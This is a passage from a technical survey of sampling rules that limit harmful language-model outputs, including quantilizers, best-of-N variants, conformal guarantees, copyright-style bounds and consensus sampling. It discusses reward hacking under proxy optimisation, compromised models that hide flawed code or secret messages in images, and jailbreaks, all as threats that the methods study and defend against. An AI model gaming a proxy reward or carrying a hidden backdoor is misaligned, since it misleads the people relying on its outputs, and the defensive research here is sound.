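∫ (true worth at rank u) × (1 + N × ln u) × uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0.

The left side is the rate at which average true worth changes as N rises. The factor 1 + N × ln u is positive only for the highest ranks. At N = 50, raising N further makes answers in the top 2% more likely and all others less likely. At the threshold, the worth gained from the top answers equals the worth lost from the others.

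This search is simplest if average true worth has only one peak. Under best-of-N and similar rules, average true worth has at most one turning point if true worth itself changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that omits this condition, which makes it too strong. For example, suppose answers are worth 1 if their proxy rank is between 0.5 and 0.95 or above 0.9995, and 0 otherwise. The average worth under best-of-N then rises from 0.45 at N = 1 to 0.75 at N = 4, falls to 0.05 at N = 100, and reaches 0.99 at N = 10,000.

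They apply the same idea to two softer versions of best-of-N. Soft best-of-N draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to an exponential of its proxy score. A second setting adjusts the choice anywhere from random to the top scorer. Like best-of-N, it caps the probability ratio at N. Best-of-Poisson, their own proposal, picks the top scorer from a random number of draws. Its largest probability ratio equals the average number of draws, so a quantilizer with the same average number of draws has the same cap. Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible KL divergence for its mean proxy rank.

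In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt with Pythia 1.4B. They simulated reward hacking by setting each answer's true worth equal to its proxy score, except among the highest scorers, where true worth fell as the proxy score rose. When this exception covered the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-N at its best setting achieved about 10% higher true worth than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

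A more realistic experiment used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. An established reward model supplied the true scores, and much smaller proxy models learned from 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. In some runs, the true score rose and then fell as selection strengthened, and tuning either the number of draws or the softness avoided the fall. In others, the proxy was misleading from the start, and it was best not to select at all. A designer could not have distinguished these cases using only proxy scores, so the method needs some true scores.

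### Adapting to the prompt

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) tries to choose how cautious to be for each prompt without true scores, using the distribution of proxy scores near their maximum. If high scores are rare, it recommends selecting strongly for them, because a cautious rule would seldom return one of the few outstanding answers. If many answers score close to the maximum, it recommends caution, because small scoring errors can then decide which answer is selected. The paper calls the second case heavy-tailed, but its scores have an upper limit, so the danger differs from the one Kwa and colleagues described for unlimited scores.

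With scores scaled to run from 0 to 1, the program draws N answers and uses roughly the top √N to estimate a number κ, which is larger when more answers crowd near the maximum. It then sets

a = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median κ across prompts, and picks one of the N answers with a probability proportional to

( 1 + (a − 1) × score/t )^(1/(a − 1)).

The setting t works like a temperature. When a is close to 1, the method is soft best-of-N, and when a is 2, the weight rises linearly with the score. With t = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 is more likely to be selected than one that scores 0.5, by a factor of 148 when a is close to 1, 2.9 when a = 1.5 and 1.8 when a = 2. The largest probability ratio cannot exceed N. If t stays fixed, it also cannot exceed the highest possible weight divided by the average weight, so it levels off as N grows.

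Hsu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and a set of everyday requests, with N up to 1,024. True scores often fell at large N under best-of-N and soft best-of-N. Under the pessimistic rule they didn't fall, but they stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true scores than the pessimistic rule and also avoided the decline.

The version of pessimism in their formulas is weaker than the original because it has no adjustable cutoff λ, so it never drops low-scoring answers, however small t is. If the experiments used this version, that would partly explain why the rule stopped improving so early. The estimate of κ is also unreliable below about 50 samples, and it describes the proxy's scores rather than its errors. For example, many answers may score near the maximum because the question is easy.

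### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another approach corrects the proxy score. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network on ordinary answers from the language model to predict the reward model's internal activations. Its predictions are accurate for similar answers but poor for unusual ones. The method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the proxy score, then applies best-of-N using the corrected score.

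The test used Llama 3.2 3B, the OASST reward model and a predictor trained only on GSM8K. The table gives percentage accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Proxy score and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

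The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, ignoring the proxy score and returning the most familiar answer worked best, which suggests that this reward model is a poor guide there. Those results are therefore weaker evidence of how much the penalty would add to a good reward model. Predicting the reward model's own activations worked much better than predicting the outputs of a random network, a standard way to detect novelty.

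This method tries to reduce the proxy's errors without lowering the cap of N on how much likelier an answer can become. If the penalty misses a harmful answer, perhaps because its wording is familiar, best-of-512 can still make that answer up to 512 times as likely. A program could combine the penalty with quantilization by ranking answers on the corrected score and then drawing at random from the top fraction.

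### Tests of a plain quantilizer

A search of arXiv found no experiment that applied a plain quantilizer to a language model. The closest evidence comes from Carey's 2019 experiments on control tasks and the theorem by Sriraman and Block.

The first Pythia experiment by Khalaf and colleagues is simple enough to show what such a test might find. Suppose an answer's true worth equals its proxy rank up to 0.95, then falls in a straight line to zero at the top rank. A single answer from the model is then worth 0.48 on average. The table compares the two rules at the same average number of draws.

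| Average draws | Best-of-N | Quantilizer, q = 1/draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

At its best setting, the quantilizer beats best-of-N because it never returns a low-scoring answer. But when q is below 0.05, every answer comes from the misjudged group, and the quantilizer does worse than best-of-N. With q = 0.2, its average stays at 0.78 no matter how many extra samples the program uses to estimate the threshold. Choosing that q in advance would require some knowledge of where the proxy is wrong, such as the true scores that HedgeTune needs.

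## Can any sampling rule put a proven limit on harmful outputs?

Several sampling rules have a proven limit on how often they fail. Conformal methods derive this limit from labelled examples, and it holds only for new prompts of the same kind. Consensus sampling and the copyright protection method it was developed from limit how much more likely an output can be than under a model assumed to be safe. A quantilizer's guarantee has the same form, and it is useful only if the safe model's rate of harm is small and measurable.

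### Calibrating the nucleus

In nucleus sampling, the kept set contains the right token with probability p only if the model's probabilities are accurate. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger, 2023) corrects p with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from held-out examples. At each position in a human-written text, the method computes a score by adding the probability of the writer's token to the probabilities of all other tokens at least as likely. In the breakfast example, the score is 0.82 if the writer chose "cereal".

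Suppose the program has 999 such scores and should keep the right token 90% of the time. It sorts the scores and uses the 900th smallest as the new p. If a new position comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it is no larger than p at least 90% of the time. The theorem also gives an upper limit on this rate, which is 90.1% here.

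The assumption behind this argument fails for successive tokens in a text, because each depends on the ones before it. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that distant tokens are nearly independent, and they got similar results when they used only one token per sentence.

In tests on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, Meta's open OPT models, which have 125 million to 30 billion parameters, were overconfident, so p had to be higher than the intended rate. Overconfidence was worst where the next-token distribution was most peaked, and it grew slightly with model size. The five open models that Garcés Arias and colleagues tested did better, coming close to the intended rate at p = 0.95. Calibration had little effect on the text OPT generated, which had a MAUVE score of 0.933, compared with 0.920 for ordinary nucleus sampling.

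This guarantee ensures that the rule keeps good tokens, but a safety limit would need to ensure that it removes bad ones. A rule that removes nothing would satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only single tokens, and almost every long human passage contains some token that the rule removes.

### Sampling until an acceptable answer appears

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to whole answers. The method returns a set of answers and limits how often the set contains no acceptable one. It draws answers one at a time and discards any that have too low a probability under the model or closely resemble an earlier answer. It stops when a confidence score for the set passes a threshold, or after 20 draws.

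If every answer had a 30% chance of being acceptable, seven draws would contain an acceptable one 92% of the time. Real chances vary between prompts and nobody knows them, so the program tries different threshold settings on calibration prompts whose answers it can check. It accepts a setting only if the number of failures is so low that a setting with a true failure rate above the target would rarely produce it. With 500 prompts, a 10% target and 95% confidence, a single setting passes if it fails on at most 38 prompts. Trying many settings requires a statistical correction.

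The theorem guarantees, at the chosen confidence level, that the accepted setting meets the target failure rate on new prompts. In tests on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, the average failure rate never exceeded this target. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities returned sets less than half as large as those from a fixed number of draws.

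A set with one acceptable answer can also contain harmful ones. An extension in the same paper comes closer to a safety limit. It splits the answers into sentences and keeps only those above a confidence cutoff, which is calibrated so that all the kept sentences are correct for a chosen share of prompts. The proof works for any yes-or-no label, so a developer could replace "correct" with "harmless". The number of labelled prompts then determines how strict the limit can be. Even if none of 10,000 calibration prompts produced a failure, the test could certify a failure rate no lower than about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) develops the approach further.

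Both conformal guarantees require new prompts to come from the same source as the calibration data. Quach and colleagues note that this excludes conversations, where each prompt depends on earlier ones, and any change in the mix of prompts. For example, a rule that fails on 1% of ordinary prompts and 50% of hostile ones has an overall failure rate of 1.5% if 1% of the calibration prompts are hostile. If attackers later send half of all prompts, the rate rises to 25.5%. Calibration can account for a known shift by giving some examples more weight, but Quach and colleagues did not test this. Even if the mix stays the same, the limit applies only to the average failure rate, so the rule can still fail on half of the hostile prompts.

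### A limit from copyright law

Copyright law allows accidental similarity but not copying. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore compare a model with a "safe" model that never saw the protected work. A model is *k-near access-free* if, for every protected work, its divergence from the corresponding safe model is at most k bits. In the strictest version, the divergence is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, so

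P(copying) ≤ 2ᵏ × P_safe(copying).

This is the quantilizer's bound with 2ᵏ in place of 1/q, and the proof is the same.

Vyas and colleagues build such a model by dividing the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, then training a separate model on each half. They give each output the lower of its two probabilities and rescale the results to sum to one. Suppose each model outputs a different memorised text half the time, and the two behave identically otherwise. Each memorised text has probability zero under the other model, so the combined model never outputs either text. Every other output becomes twice as likely, so k is 1. In general, 2ᵏ is at most one divided by the sum of the lower probabilities before rescaling.

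A second procedure starts from a model trained on all the data and rejects any output that is more than a set number of times likelier under that model than under either half-data model. Vyas and colleagues tried this on an image model that had memorised two pictures. With a threshold of 2⁵⁰⁰, the procedure rejected 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 accepted ones was a copy. This threshold means the procedure can make an output at most about 2⁵⁰⁰ times likelier than it would be under a safe model. They estimate that a safe model would produce an exact copy with a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the procedure would produce one with a probability of at most about 2⁻⁷¹⁸⁰.

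Text has a similar advantage. For the larger of two language models, the average cap per token was only 7% of the entropy. If a safe model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰, a cap of 7% of those 300 bits lets the probability rise by a factor of 2²¹, or about two million, and the passage remains practically impossible. This reasoning doesn't apply to harmful advice, which can be worded in countless ways. If a safe model gives harmful advice once in a million answers, a two-million-fold increase would allow it in every answer.

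The guarantee also does not fully protect copyright. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. The definition does not prevent copying through a series of prompts, or through a single prompt based on a work's uncopyrightable ideas.

### Consensus sampling

Inspecting a model's output cannot reveal every harm. For example, a compromised model can hide an undetectable message in an ordinary-looking image. But that model gives the image a much higher probability than uncompromised models do. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses this difference to extend the copyright method to models that an attacker may control.

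A developer chooses the number of models assumed to be safe, s, without having to know which ones they are, and a maximum number of rounds, R. The program then works as follows:

1. It picks a model at random and draws an answer from it.
2. It computes the answer's probability under every model.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them.
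4. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

In an invented example with three models, the third is compromised and usually writes code with a hidden flaw. With s = 2:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two lowest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain code | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.72 |
| Detailed code | 0.399 | 0.499 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
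| Flawed code | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Picking a model at random would return the flawed code 30% of the time. Consensus sampling with R = 5 returns it 0.19% of the time and abstains in 3.1% of cases.

The theorem limits the risk to at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, or 0.5% here. In any one round, the chance of returning a particular answer equals the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. This cannot exceed the answer's average probability under the safe models, whichever they are, and R rounds can multiply it by at most R. The probability ratio is therefore capped at R, as in a quantilizer with q = 1/R whose base distribution is the average of the safe models. As with a quantilizer, the bound holds without anyone having to define harm.

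An attacker would have to plant the same hidden trigger in more than k − s of the k models. Consensus sampling protects less against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) because some jailbreaks work on many models.

How often the program abstains depends on how much the models overlap. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the program abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ after R rounds. Keeping this below 10% takes 22 rounds, which allows up to 22 times the safe models' risk. If the overlap were one in a million, the program might need more than a million rounds to answer half the time, and could then allow more than a million times the safe models' risk. Overlap is easier to get on short, constrained answers. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts, and they suggest training models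 to stay close to a shared distribution, perhaps that of a small trusted model.

The image experiment did not test this difficulty, because both honest sources were the same model, Janus-Pro-7B, and so overlapped completely. Consensus sampling returned no image with a hidden message on any of the 30 prompts, and the abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of hidden messages could still be as high as 12%.

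*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a method meant to reduce abstention. In one version, the program flips a coin after the last round to decide whether to abstain. If it doesn't abstain, it takes the s rejected answers that came closest to acceptance and scores each by adding up the n − s highest probabilities that the n models give it. It then returns the answer with the highest score. Kalai and colleagues proved that their rule has the best possible trade-off, so any rule that abstains less must have a higher worst-case cap. In the code example, the coin flip would raise the chance of flawed code from 0.19% to at least 0.7%, above the original limit of 0.5%. When the flawed answer is one of the two rejected answers closest to acceptance, it is selected because the compromised model gives it such a high probability.

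### How many harmless samples are enough?

A cap on the probability ratio becomes a limit on harm only when someone knows the base rate. The simplest way to estimate it is to draw answers from the base model and check them. If the true rate of harm is r, then 10,000 independent answers are all harmless with probability

(1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

If a model gives harmful answers at rate r, the chance that 10,000 independent samples are all harmless is (1 − r)^10,000. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.0003, so after 10,000 harmless answers, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 in 10,000. A 0.01-quantilizer that samples from this model can make harmful answers up to 100 times as likely, so its limit is about 3%.

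| Harmless answers in the test | Limit for the base model | Limit for q = 0.1 | Limit for q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| 300,000,000 | 0.000001% | 0.00001% | 0.0001% |

A developer could instead test the quantilizer's own answers. If all 10,000 answers tested were harmless, the limit would be 0.03% rather than 3%. At q = 0.01, each answer takes an average of 100 draws from the base model, so the test needs about a million draws. A million harmless answers from the base model would give the same 0.03% limit, but people would have to check all of them. That limit would hold for any proxy score, whereas a test of the quantilizer's answers applies only to the score it used.

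Either test works only if the checker recognises harm and the test prompts resemble those in use.

### Estimating rarer events

With n samples, plain sampling gives little information about events much rarer than 1 in n. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that could estimate the probabilities of such events. They gave random inputs to small models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the most likely output. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 model runs.

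Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the event more likely, then gives them less weight to correct for oversampling. If the search makes an input appear 1,000 times as often as it normally would, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. The other approach, which doesn't need to find any example of the event, splits the model's internal activations into two parts and treats them as independent, so 65,000 observations of each part give about 4 billion combinations.

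For the four-layer model, the best importance sampling method was typically off by a factor of about 5. The method that recombined activations was off by a factor of about 9, and guessing the same value for every token was off by a factor of about 14. These are root-mean-square errors on a logarithmic scale. They make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

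Parulekar and Liu (2026) object to that adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They also found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens and that recombining activations tends to overestimate. Their method reaches a rare event in stages, just as six one-in-ten chances multiply to one in a million. It was more accurate than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models when errors in both directions counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it erred on the high side. For a safety limit, an estimate of zero is the most dangerous error because multiplying it by a safety factor still gives zero.

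All these tests concern a single token, which a developer could block. Wu and Hilton point out that the harms people worry about usually involve long outputs or actions in the world.

### Forecasting harm from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studies larger models and more realistic harms, such as instructions for making dangerous substances. The method measures how likely each test query is to produce the harmful output, even if that output never appears in the test. It then fits a trend to the ten riskiest queries and extends it to larger numbers of queries. For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of e⁻¹⁶, about one in 9 million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has e⁻⁸, about one in 3,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast for the riskiest query is about one in 55 among 10,000 queries and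 one in 7 among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by far more, and the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). They were too low in 34% of cases. These forecasts were for the probability of one fixed sentence. A smaller test used repeated sampling to estimate the chance of any useful harmful answer, and its average error was a factor of 1.5.

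They also found that the total risk can be high even when each query carries little risk. If each of a million queries independently had a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, the chance of at least one harmful output would be about 63%.

A forecast of the base rate is an estimate, not an upper limit, and any error in it carries over proportionally to a quantilizer's bound. If the true base rate is 50 times the forecast, the bound must also be 50 times as high. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same source, and they did not study attackers who adapt their queries to the model.
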